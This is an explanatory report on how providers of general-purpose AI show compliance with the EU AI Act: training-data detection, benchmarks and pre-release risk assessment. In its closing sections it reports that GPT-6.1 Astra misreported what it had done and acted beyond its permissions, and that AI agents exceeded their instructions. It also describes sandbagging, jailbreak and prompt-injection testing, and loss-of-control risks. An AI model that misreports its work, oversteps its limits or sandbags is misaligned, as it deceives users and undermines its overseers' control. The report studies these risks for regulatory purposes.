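Researchers have also tried to detect training data from the model itself. If a model reproduces several pages of a novel word for word, it almost certainly trained on that text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. But the models in the study had not memorised most books, so failing to extract a text is weak evidence that the provider left it out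 of the training data. A successful extraction also does not show whether the provider had a licence or where it found the copy.

When a model cannot recite a text, researchers use membership inference to test whether the text was in its training data. They measure how well the model predicts the text, on the theory that it will do unusually well on text it has already seen. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data was public, and found that the methods barely beat random guessing in most settings. Some earlier successes occurred because the training texts were older than the comparison texts and the method had picked up the difference in date.

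*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) uses a more powerful method that requires training many comparison models. In practical settings, the method still ranked a training text above an outside text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Error rates like these make it risky to accuse a provider over a single article. Suppose a test catches 20% of the articles a provider used and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A newspaper runs it on 10,000 articles, of which the provider used 500. The test flags 100 of the 500 and 95 of the remaining 9,500, so the provider did not use nearly half of the flagged articles.

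The total would be more informative than any individual flag. If the provider had used none of the articles, the newspaper would expect about 100 flags, but it got 195. That is strong evidence that the provider used some of the archive, though it does not show which articles. This holds only if the 1% figure is right. To measure it, the newspaper needs otherwise similar articles that the provider definitely did not use, and those are hard to find.

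### How well providers have met the summary duty

Outsiders can grade the public summaries. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) divided the template into 242 checks and scored each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. They gave the important checks more weight and combined the results into one grade for transparency and another for usefulness.

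In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish a summary of training data began, researchers could find only five documents to grade. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best, for the Swiss model family Apertus, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The worst, for Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 33% and 25%, though the researchers were not sure that Microsoft had intended it as the official summary. Its entry for the template's question about whether the model had trained on public data was that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information.

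*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, from the advocacy group Open Future, suggested in December 2025 that providers might be stalling until enforcement started. Later counts fit that explanation. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 and had graded 64.

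The top grades went mostly to smaller developers such as Pleias and OpenLLM France. OpenAI's summaries received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Google's received C+ and C, and most of Anthropic's received C and D+. The lab also found no summary for 46 models that it thought needed one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the main faults in the summaries as of August. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most named Common Crawl without saying which version they used, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Some left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, so a reader can't tell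 whether it did.

These grades do not show that a provider broke the law, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and treat optional fields as compulsory to reward providers that disclose more. The list of missing summaries is preliminary, and one summary may lawfully cover several models.

The method also cannot detect a false answer. If a provider answers "no" to the question about crawling, the scoring drops the follow-up questions to avoid penalising developers that did not crawl. A false "no" could therefore earn a better grade than an honest but incomplete "yes".

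Outsiders cannot grade the technical documentation in this way, because providers do not have to publish it. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a survey of voluntary documentation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the customary public description of a model.

### Why security needs a different kind of test

Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity protection, and an auditor has to examine the company's computers, buildings and staff to check it. Testing the model can't show whether its weights are secure, because its answers are the same whether the weights are stored on an encrypted server or an unprotected memory stick. Its answers about the network it runs on are also unreliable.

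The auditor can check a signatory's security against the Code. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to keep out, including insiders and outside groups without state backing, and take security measures suited to those attackers. These include keeping track of every copy of the model's weights, encrypting the weights, limiting who can access them and guarding against dishonest staff.

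An auditor can check many of these directly. It can search the company's storage for copies of the weights that are missing from the inventory, or compare the list of people with access against the list of current employees. It can also hire a team to attack the company by sending staff fake emails, looking for unpatched software or trying to walk into a data centre. Trying to log in can reveal a forgotten server that accepts a password alone, even if the company's written policy requires two-step login everywhere.

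A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt shows only that a particular team did not get in with the time and methods it had. A foreign intelligence service would have more of both. Whether protection is adequate therefore depends on a policy decision about which attackers the provider should have to resist.

Testing the model matters for one part of the Code's security commitment. A model is exempt if it is less capable than another model whose weights anyone can download, since thieves would gain little by stealing it. To claim the exemption, a provider has to compare the two models' capabilities.

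### Incident reporting before and after release

No one can know before release whether a provider will report serious incidents involving its model. An auditor can only check whether the provider is prepared to report them, for instance by submitting an invented complaint about a cyberattack and tracking whether it reaches someone with the authority to report it.

In the Safety and Security chapter, signatories recognise that they need to keep records before any incident occurs. Information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered, and the company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of a serious incident.

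After release, the AI Office can compare the reports it receives with what it hears from customers, whistleblowers and the press. If a hospital complains of a serious failure that the provider didn't report, the Office has a specific incident to ask about. If nobody has complained, a lack of reports is hard to interpret, because the provider may have had no incidents, missed them or chosen not to report them. The reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm and apply only once the provider knows of an incident.

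### Where testing the model counts most

Testing provides the most evidence about compliance with the duty to evaluate models with systemic risk. An outside team can repeat the provider's tests, see whether it gets similar scores and try attacks that the provider missed. But good results do not establish compliance even with this duty. Article 55 requires the provider to do the evaluation, so a provider that released a harmless model without testing it would still have broken Article 55. The auditor also needs the provider's test records and enough expertise to judge whether the methods were up to date.

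Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable is even harder. Under the Code, signatories set their own risk tiers and acceptance criteria and have to justify them. A test can show that a model has reached a tier, but not whether the provider set that tier at the right level.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers also decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The AI Office could then see, for example, that one provider stopped testing after two weeks and another after two months, and could ask the first why. The Office would still have to decide whether two weeks was enough.

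## Turning legal duties into benchmarks

The Act does not specify which tests a provider should run. Several research groups have tried to address this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and anyone with access to a model can repeat them. It is much harder to show that a score is relevant to the legal duty.

### From a legal phrase to a score

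*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) presented the first benchmark suite organised around the AI Act. The table shows how the suite turns the Act's wording on one requirement, resilience to cyberattack, into a number.

| Step | Resilience to cyberattack |
|---|---|
| Legal text | High-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their "use, outputs or performance" (Article 15). Providers of models with systemic risk must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" (Article 55) |
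| Technical requirement | The model keeps to its instructions when someone attacks it |
| Measurable property | How well it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards) and prompt injection (planted text that overrides its instructions) |
| Benchmarks | TensorTrust, in which attackers try to hijack the model's task or extract its secret instructions; RuLES, 14 scenarios in which a user tries to make it break a rule |
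| Aggregate | An average from 0 to 1: GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.77 and Mistral-7B 0.27 |
| Pass mark | None |

The third row omits much of the legal meaning in the first. COMPL-AI tests the model on its own, so Guldimann and colleagues considered only attacks on the language model itself. The score therefore does not measure the security of the weights and servers, which the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 also covers. The score is better evidence about the separate duty to carry out adversarial testing, although a fixed list of attacks is a weak substitute for a skilled person inventing new ones.

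Averaging the scores loses more information. Guldimann and colleagues combined GPT-4 Turbo's 0.77 on cyberattacks with its 0.90 for robustness to get 0.83 for "technical robustness and safety". They then averaged that with its scores for four other principles (1.00, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.98) to get 0.84 overall. Mistral-7B's 0.27 on cyberattacks became 0.40 after the first step and 0.72 after the second. The two models were 0.50 apart on cyberattacks but only 0.12 apart overall, partly because every model scored at least 0.96 on two of the five principles.

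They weighted everything equally because the Act does not rank its requirements. Equal weighting can still mean averaging by principle or by technical requirement, and the choice can change which model scores higher. Yi-34B finishes just ahead of Mixtral-8x7B when averaged by principle (0.75 against 0.74) but just behind it when averaged by technical requirement (0.68 against 0.69).

### What COMPL-AI measured and what it could not

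Guldimann and colleagues ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, nine of them open and three closed. The full suite had 27 benchmarks, according to INSAIT, one of the institutes that developed it. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. Most models did poorly on fairness, but all did well at avoiding toxic text. One fairness test checks whether a model's judgement of someone's income depends on their sex. Strong general abilities did not guarantee good results elsewhere. Mixtral, for example, scored 0.68 on capabilities but 0.32 on cyberattacks.

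Some requirements had no usable test. Guldimann and colleagues found no clear technical definition of corrigibility, or how easily a system's results can be corrected or reversed, and no reliable way to measure whether a language model's output can be explained. They derived no requirement from the principle of human oversight, because that principle concerns the whole system and the people around it.

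Other tests revealed little. The privacy test checked for particular personal details without access to most of the models' training data. It found none, so every model scored 1. The copyright test had a similar weakness, since it checked only whether models had memorised certain popular books. Every model scored 0 on traceability because none came with a built-in watermark.

Guldimann and colleagues judged that none of the models complied with the Act, mainly because their developers had disclosed too little about training and training data. This was the study's firmest conclusion about compliance, and it did not come from the benchmarks.

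COMPL-AI also covers much more than the duties of model providers. Each of its 18 technical requirements is tagged with the kinds of model or system it applies to. Sixteen apply to high-risk systems, and four of those apply to nothing else. Only two, on copyright and on summarising evaluations, apply solely to general-purpose models. Some of the shared requirements have little basis in Chapter V. For example, the link between fairness and general-purpose models relies on a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, rather than on Article 53 or 55. A provider could therefore get a poor COMPL-AI score without breaching either article.

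The developers have since rebuilt the suite, according to COMPL-AI's *compl ai*, the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. They replaced benchmarks that had become too easy or had leaked into training data, and expanded the suite to cover risks as well as technical requirements. The new version runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. It also scores some tests differently, for example by reading the model's full answer to a multiple-choice question instead of the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark, so a legal pass mark based on the first version would have needed replacing.

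### How much of the Code existing benchmarks cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) started instead with benchmarks already in use and asked which of the 13 capabilities and nine propensities in the Code of Practice each question tested. They chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. Five were ones that leading developers report, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, and the sixth was Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled every question and could assign it to more than one category.

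| Capability or propensity in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
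| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding or conflicting with other AI systems | 0 |

The large numbers overstate the coverage. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the hallucination questions are ordinary MMLU questions, where a wrong answer may only mean that the model did not know the right one. The 6,649 MMLU questions labelled as testing images or other media contain only text.

To check the labels, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. Gemini's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Both scores are good, but only about a fifth of the sample was labelled by more than one expert, and Prandi and colleagues do not report how often the experts agreed with each other. They also used the same sample to choose Gemini over two other models, which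 probably inflates its scores slightly.

The sample was also too small to test the rarest categories. Only 17 of the nearly 195,000 questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, so a sample of 597 would most likely contain none. The agreement figures therefore provide almost no evidence about whether Gemini would recognise such a question. Some labels also look wrong. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an academic exam, as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully.

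The main finding probably holds despite these problems, since nobody would expect general-knowledge questions to test self-replication. But it covers only six benchmarks, and developers run other tests. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on it. They also left out coding benchmarks, and they acknowledge that companies commission specialised tests and often keep them confidential. The study is good evidence that a provider cannot satisfy Article 55 by submitting its MMLU score, but much weaker evidence that no suitable tests exist.

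### Changing the wording and the setting

A year later, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, assembled 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. They sorted them into the Code's four main systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. They ran the items on 18 models in three stages:

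1. They gave the model the original item. This result does not count towards the final score, because the model may have seen a public benchmark during training.
2. They altered the item without meaning to change the harm it tests. They paraphrased it, made it more or less formal, reframed the request (for example as "List the steps for…"), or asked the model to reconsider its first answer.
3. They put the request into an invented "agentic" setting, with a job for the model, background documents and a user who has a reason to ask.

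Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores indicate safer behavior. The average score gives equal weight to the second and third stages. The worst-case score takes the model's lowest result on each item across those stages, then averages them. If a model refused every reworded version of a harmful request but complied in the agentic setting, that item would contribute 50 to the average score and 0 to the worst-case score.

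| Model | Original | Reworded | Agentic | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 87 | 93 | 90 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 79 | 88 | 84 | 65 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79 | 79 | 66 | 72 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 73 | 72 | 72 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72 | 69 | 52 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 48 | 51 | 38 | 45 | 16 |

Rewording the items changed no model's overall score by more than 4 points. The agentic setting had a much larger effect, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8 points and lowering DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 21. A provider that reported only scores on the original items would have made those two models look much more alike than they did in the agentic setting.

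Worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same average, but Llama's worst-case score was 14 points lower because it was much less consistent from one version of an item to the next. If a regulator set the pass mark at 70, 13 of the 18 models would pass on their average scores, but only two, both Claude models, would pass on their worst-case scores.

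For a risk such as help with a biological weapon, the worst-case score seems more relevant, since an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works. But it is awkward as a legal measure because each extra version of an item gives the model another chance to fail, so the score can fall as testers add versions even if the model has not changed. A pass mark would need a fixed number of versions and set rules for writing them.

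The dashboard also lets users decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. It combines the safety score s with a capability score c as follows:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

At w = 0 the score depends only on safety, and at w = 1 only on capability. For example, a capable model with s = 85 and c = 60 scores well above a weaker one with s = 60 and c = 20 when only safety counts. At w = 0.5, however, the capable model scores about 58 and the weaker one about 69. Whether the more capable model counts as riskier therefore depends on the value of w, which the Act does not specify.

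Emmerson and colleagues checked two parts of the method against human judgement. Two language models graded the replies that had no fixed answer. On 95 sampled replies, they agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other (kappa of 0.78 and 0.79 for the models, 0.82 between humans). The alterations were less reliable. One person compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but this fell to 67% for manipulation items and to half for paraphrased manipulation items.

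Some of the changes in score may also come from the way the agentic scenarios were written, not just from the context they add. In the paper's own example, the generated instructions tell the model to work "without external compliance or ethical constraints". A model that then complies may be following this instruction to ignore ethics, which few ordinary products would include.

### Online compliance checkers

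Companies that want a quicker answer can use online tools, most of which ask about a product and then list the rules that apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them, including COMPL-AI and the Commission's own checker. Nine covered Article 51, which defines which models carry systemic risk, but only seven covered the duties in Article 53 and six covered those in Article 55. Tao and colleagues suggest that a questionnaire can sort products into legal categories fairly easily, but that checking the duties requires evidence from inside the company.

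They also collected 48 reports from the eight checkers that use questionnaires. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained hedging words such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is reasonable, because the answer can depend on facts the tool does not have, but the reports often did not list the missing facts. One report for the provider of a general-purpose model stated that high-risk obligations "may apply directly or indirectly", with no explanation of how to find out.

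Checkers that use a language model can also give different results depending on the model. One classified the same product as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk, and therefore allowed, when it ran on GPT-5. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) provides a dataset for measuring how well language models make such judgements. Tao and colleagues advise companies to use the checkers for a first orientation, not as evidence of compliance.

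### Whether a score needs a pass mark

No benchmark score can settle whether a provider has complied, because there is no legal pass mark. Guldimann and colleagues write that they cannot translate their own suite's results into statements about compliance until there are standards. A pass mark of 0.75 set by a researcher is only that researcher's opinion, and a provider that scores 0.74 does not break the law by missing it.

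One response is to state the chosen pass mark explicitly. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) defines 43 pass-or-fail checks that run automatically before a company releases an AI system and while people use it. Most implement the duties for high-risk systems. One check concerns Article 53 and confirms that the provider of the underlying model has published its training-data summary in a machine-readable form, so a summary that revealed almost nothing would still pass.

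For robustness, where the Act asks for "appropriate levels", Paul and Nandy calculate the pass mark from three declared numbers:

pass mark = the higher of (minimum level) and (claimed score − tolerated drop)

If a provider claims that its system resists 95% of attacks, with a tolerance of 5 points and a minimum of 85%, the system must resist 90%. The software records all three numbers and their sources, so an assessor can dispute them. But a provider that claimed 88% would have to reach only 85%, so modest claims make the test easier. Only the minimum prevents a provider from setting itself a trivial target, and Paul and Nandy would take that minimum from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Someone still has to choose the threshold that the law doesn't specify, although the formula makes its absence easier to see and the choice easier to argue about.

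On a financial advice chatbot, the checks found all eight problems that a manual audit had found, and took 18 hours of labour instead of 72. But Paul and Nandy tested only two systems, and they used their own reading of the Act to decide what counted as a failure.

Another approach is to stop good results from cancelling out bad ones. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting eight separate ratings from 0 to 4. Separate ratings would have kept Mistral-7B's weakness against cyberattacks from being hidden in an overall score of 0.72. If at least 20% of an AI agent's actions are unsafe, its safety rating is 0 however well it does on other safety tests. Anyone who wants a single overall figure must declare the weights before scoring. The researchers chose the 20% limit themselves, and they do not offer the framework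 as a replacement for legal assessment.

The better reply to the objection is that a score can be useful evidence without a pass mark. Guldimann and colleagues note that legal texts deliberately leave judges some discretion, and words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" do that here. An official deciding whether a provider's testing was adequate can consider a score without treating it as decisive. If a model does much worse than its competitors on a relevant test, the AI Office can ask about that result. If it does well on average but badly in the worst case, the Office can ask which requests it failed on and what the provider did about those failures. Some scores also have a kind of threshold in the risk tiers that signatories of the Code set for themselves.

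Low scores are more useful than high ones for assessing compliance, because a failure reveals more than a pass. A model that refuses a harmful request may have recognised the test, or may comply with another version of the request that nobody tried. People also tend to overlook such limits. Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 users of their dashboard, and 20 said they understood what a score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. Partly for this reason, Prandi and colleagues advise regulators to ask for a "portfolio of evidence" that combines benchmark scores with attacks by human experts and monitoring of the model in use.

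## How a provider assesses systemic risk before release

Benchmark scores are only one input to the assessment. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, points out that the Act leaves it unclear how a provider should assess and mitigate systemic risk in practice. The European Commission's Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure that signatories must complete before releasing a model.

Each signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risk across all its models. The signatory must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Because the notification can come before training ends, the Framework may be due while the model is still unfinished. METR (2025) has released a public-domain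 template written to fit the Code.

During development, the provider runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computation. The tests can be automated, and they don't have to meet the standards for the full assessment before release.

### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

The provider first lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power. For each risk, the provider considers what the model can do, what it tends to do, and its affordances, meaning what its setting lets it do, such as using tools or controlling machinery. The provider then keeps the risks that fit the Act's definition of systemic risk.

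It must also include four risks whatever it thinks of its own model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, including making such weapons much easier to develop or more destructive;
- loss of control, which could come from a model that deceives people, copies itself or resists having its goals changed;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure;
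- harmful manipulation, meaning strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

This rule matters because companies have left some of these risks out. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that the AI company Cohere excluded radiological and nuclear risks, and risks from autonomous models, from its published framework because it considered the research on them immature. Under this rule, a signatory whose model carries systemic risk could not exclude them.

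Next, the provider writes scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm. The Code lets the provider decide how many to write and in how much detail, as long as both are "appropriate". Stelling and colleagues give an example from Meta's framework, in which a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network and holds it to ransom without human help. Meta pairs this scenario with a measurable ability, completing difficult hacking exercises as well as a professional. Without a scenario, a tester would have little basis for choosing one cyber test over another.

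A provider can only write scenarios for risks it has thought of. Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks of 12 companies and found that none had committed to a process for discovering new categories of risk.

### Testing the model

The provider then analyses each risk. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as published research, records of past incidents and the abilities of rival models. It uses this information to design tests, which may include question sets, attacks by experts, simulations and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour they did not plan to look for.

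Appendix 3 of the Code sets three standards for the quality of these tests:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself. The provider can support this with large samples, repeated runs and checks that the questions did not leak into the training data.
- External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. The provider can document how the test setting differs from real use.
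- Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

The Code also requires thorough elicitation, which is technical work to bring out a model's full abilities. Testers have to match the skill and resources of the attackers in the scenario, and the tools that real products will give the model. This can change the result. If a model breaks into a server in 3% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse because it is being tested.

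For the same reason, testers need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. If a model refuses to answer a question about nerve agents, the tester learns that the refusal worked but not whether the model could have answered correctly. Testers should also have access to the model's internal workings and written reasoning where appropriate. The provider also tests the safeguards, including against people trying to defeat them.

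The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, which is long relative to the pace of releases in this industry. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month, and had planned another release for October.

In addition to doing its own testing, the provider must bring in qualified external evaluators who have no financial, operational or management dependence on it. It can do without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

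Independence can be hard to combine with close access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards in a secure on-site environment. The arrangement includes conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Assessors inside the company can see much more than outsiders with an ordinary account, but they rely on the company for their working conditions. Showing that they meet the Code's definition of independence may therefore take more effort.

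### Estimating the risk and deciding whether to release

The provider combines the test results with the scenarios to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Under the Code, the provider can express this estimate as a word such as "moderate", a position in a table of probability and impact, or a range of numbers. Even a numerical estimate can be very imprecise. If a provider puts the yearly chance of a major cyberattack at 0.1–1% and the damage at €1–10 billion, the expected loss could be from €1 million to €100 million a year.

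To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider compares the model with risk tiers, which are measurable levels the provider has set in advance. Tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also refer to its propensities (what it tends to do) or the risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Providers may use other criteria for risks that tiers do not suit, but not for the four compulsory risks.

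The comparison must include a safety margin, because the model's abilities may improve after the assessment, the tests may not have brought out everything it could do, and people may learn to get round its safeguards. Suppose a tier starts at completing 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 42%. If better elicitation later raised the scores of the provider's earlier models by about ten points, a ten-point margin would put the new model at 52%, and the provider should treat it as having reached the tier. A five-point margin would leave it below the tier. The Code does not say how large the margin should be.

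A provider may still release a model that reaches a tier if it puts in place the safeguards that the Framework outlines for that tier and finds the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

The same decision applies to further development and to use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this internal deployment as a separate stage, with its own monitoring and alignment tests, which check how well a model does what people want.

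### How OpenAI judged Astra's hacking abilities

OpenAI's assessment of Astra's capacity for cyber offence combined measurement and judgement. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Given suitable access and tools, a model at this level can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-protected systems without step-by-step human direction.

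Testers can measure parts of this by counting the flaws a model finds, checking whether its attacks work, and recording any human help. But someone has to decide how many systems count as "many", which are "well-protected", and which tools are "right". OpenAI had earlier concluded that Astra might reach the level. After further tests, it concluded that Astra did, though it still presents this as a belief.

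That judgement is fairly safe, because a working attack proves that the model can produce one. Placing Astra below the level would have been harder to justify, since even a capable model can fail a test if the testers use it badly.

The next decision, about safeguards, relied even more on judgement. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework aimed to prevent misuse by resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful activity and limiting access to trusted users. Neither OpenAI nor the other companies had set a measurable target, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. If tests showed that 2% of jailbreaks worked, OpenAI would still have to decide whether 2% was low enough for a model that can break into well-protected systems. It released Astra that month with stronger safeguards, so it evidently judged the remaining risk acceptable.

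In the version of the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, OpenAI's tiers were High and Critical. If OpenAI uses the same tiers for the AI Office, this result means it also needs to add a higher one for cyber offence, because the Code requires a tier that the model has not reached.

### What a provider can skip for a similar model

Companies often release models that are very similar to earlier ones, and repeating every test would add little. Appendix 2 of the Code therefore lets a provider compare the new model with a "safe reference model". The provider must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the provider developed it, and must have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have completed the full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. This means an older model can serve as the reference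 without having gone through the Code's procedure.

The new model counts as similarly safe or safer for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different scenario for that risk.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or minor differences that do not materially increase the risk.
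3. The provider knows of no difference in abilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

The provider then does not need external evaluators for that risk, or have to give outside researchers free access to the model after release to study it. If the model qualifies for every risk it poses, the provider can skip the regular six-monthly updates to its report. It must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

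The Code does not clearly prevent a provider from using model A as the reference for model B, and then B as the reference for model C. C could then be noticeably more capable than A even if the increase at each step was immaterial. The third condition gives some protection, but only against differences the provider knows about. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

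### The Model Report

The provider sets out the results in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report must contain:

- a description of the model, its different versions and its expected uses, including the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation);
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the safety margins, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold;
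- the test results, the methods of elicitation, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards;
- at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards and their limitations, and the security measures;
- any available reports from external evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none;
- an outline of how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months.

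The examples let the AI Office check the provider's interpretation of a score. A model might have scored low on a dangerous task only because a software fault kept cutting off its answers. But if the fault affected 10% of the answers, there would be a 59% chance that five random examples included none of those. The Office would need 29 examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one cut-off answer. It can ask for a larger sample, though it might not think to do so if the first five looked normal.

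The justification resembles the safety cases used in other dangerous industries, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should need structured safety documentation even to continue a frontier reinforcement learning run, long before release. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities emerging at each level make it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A Model Report may therefore contain all the required parts and still be much weaker evidence than the equivalent document for an aircraft.

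The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security law requires it. The Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it considers that the provider is acting in good faith. In that case, it first receives an interim report with the justification and any information about wider changes in systemic risk. The public could therefore use a model for three weeks before the Office sees the full test results. In either case, the provider does not have to wait for the Office's approval to release the model. The provider must update the report if the justification is materially undermined.

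Outsiders may see much less, because signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

An assessment before release can change a company's plans. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

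Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company's latest model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont reported that OpenAI was delaying the release, while Zeff reported that it was scrapping the release to work on the safety of future models.

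OpenAI gave up a more capable product close to its launch, which is good evidence that the tests affected its decision, though they may not have been the only reason. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and Beaumont notes that industry leaders were due to meet President Trump the next day. A company under less public pressure might have released a model with the same test results.

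The case also shows a possible gap in the Code. Tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though the model could attack well-protected systems, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. A provider whose tiers covered only capabilities could have recorded the same dishonesty in its tests without reaching a tier that required it to act. It would still have to consider the finding in its overall decision, but it would not have set a limit in advance for that behavior.

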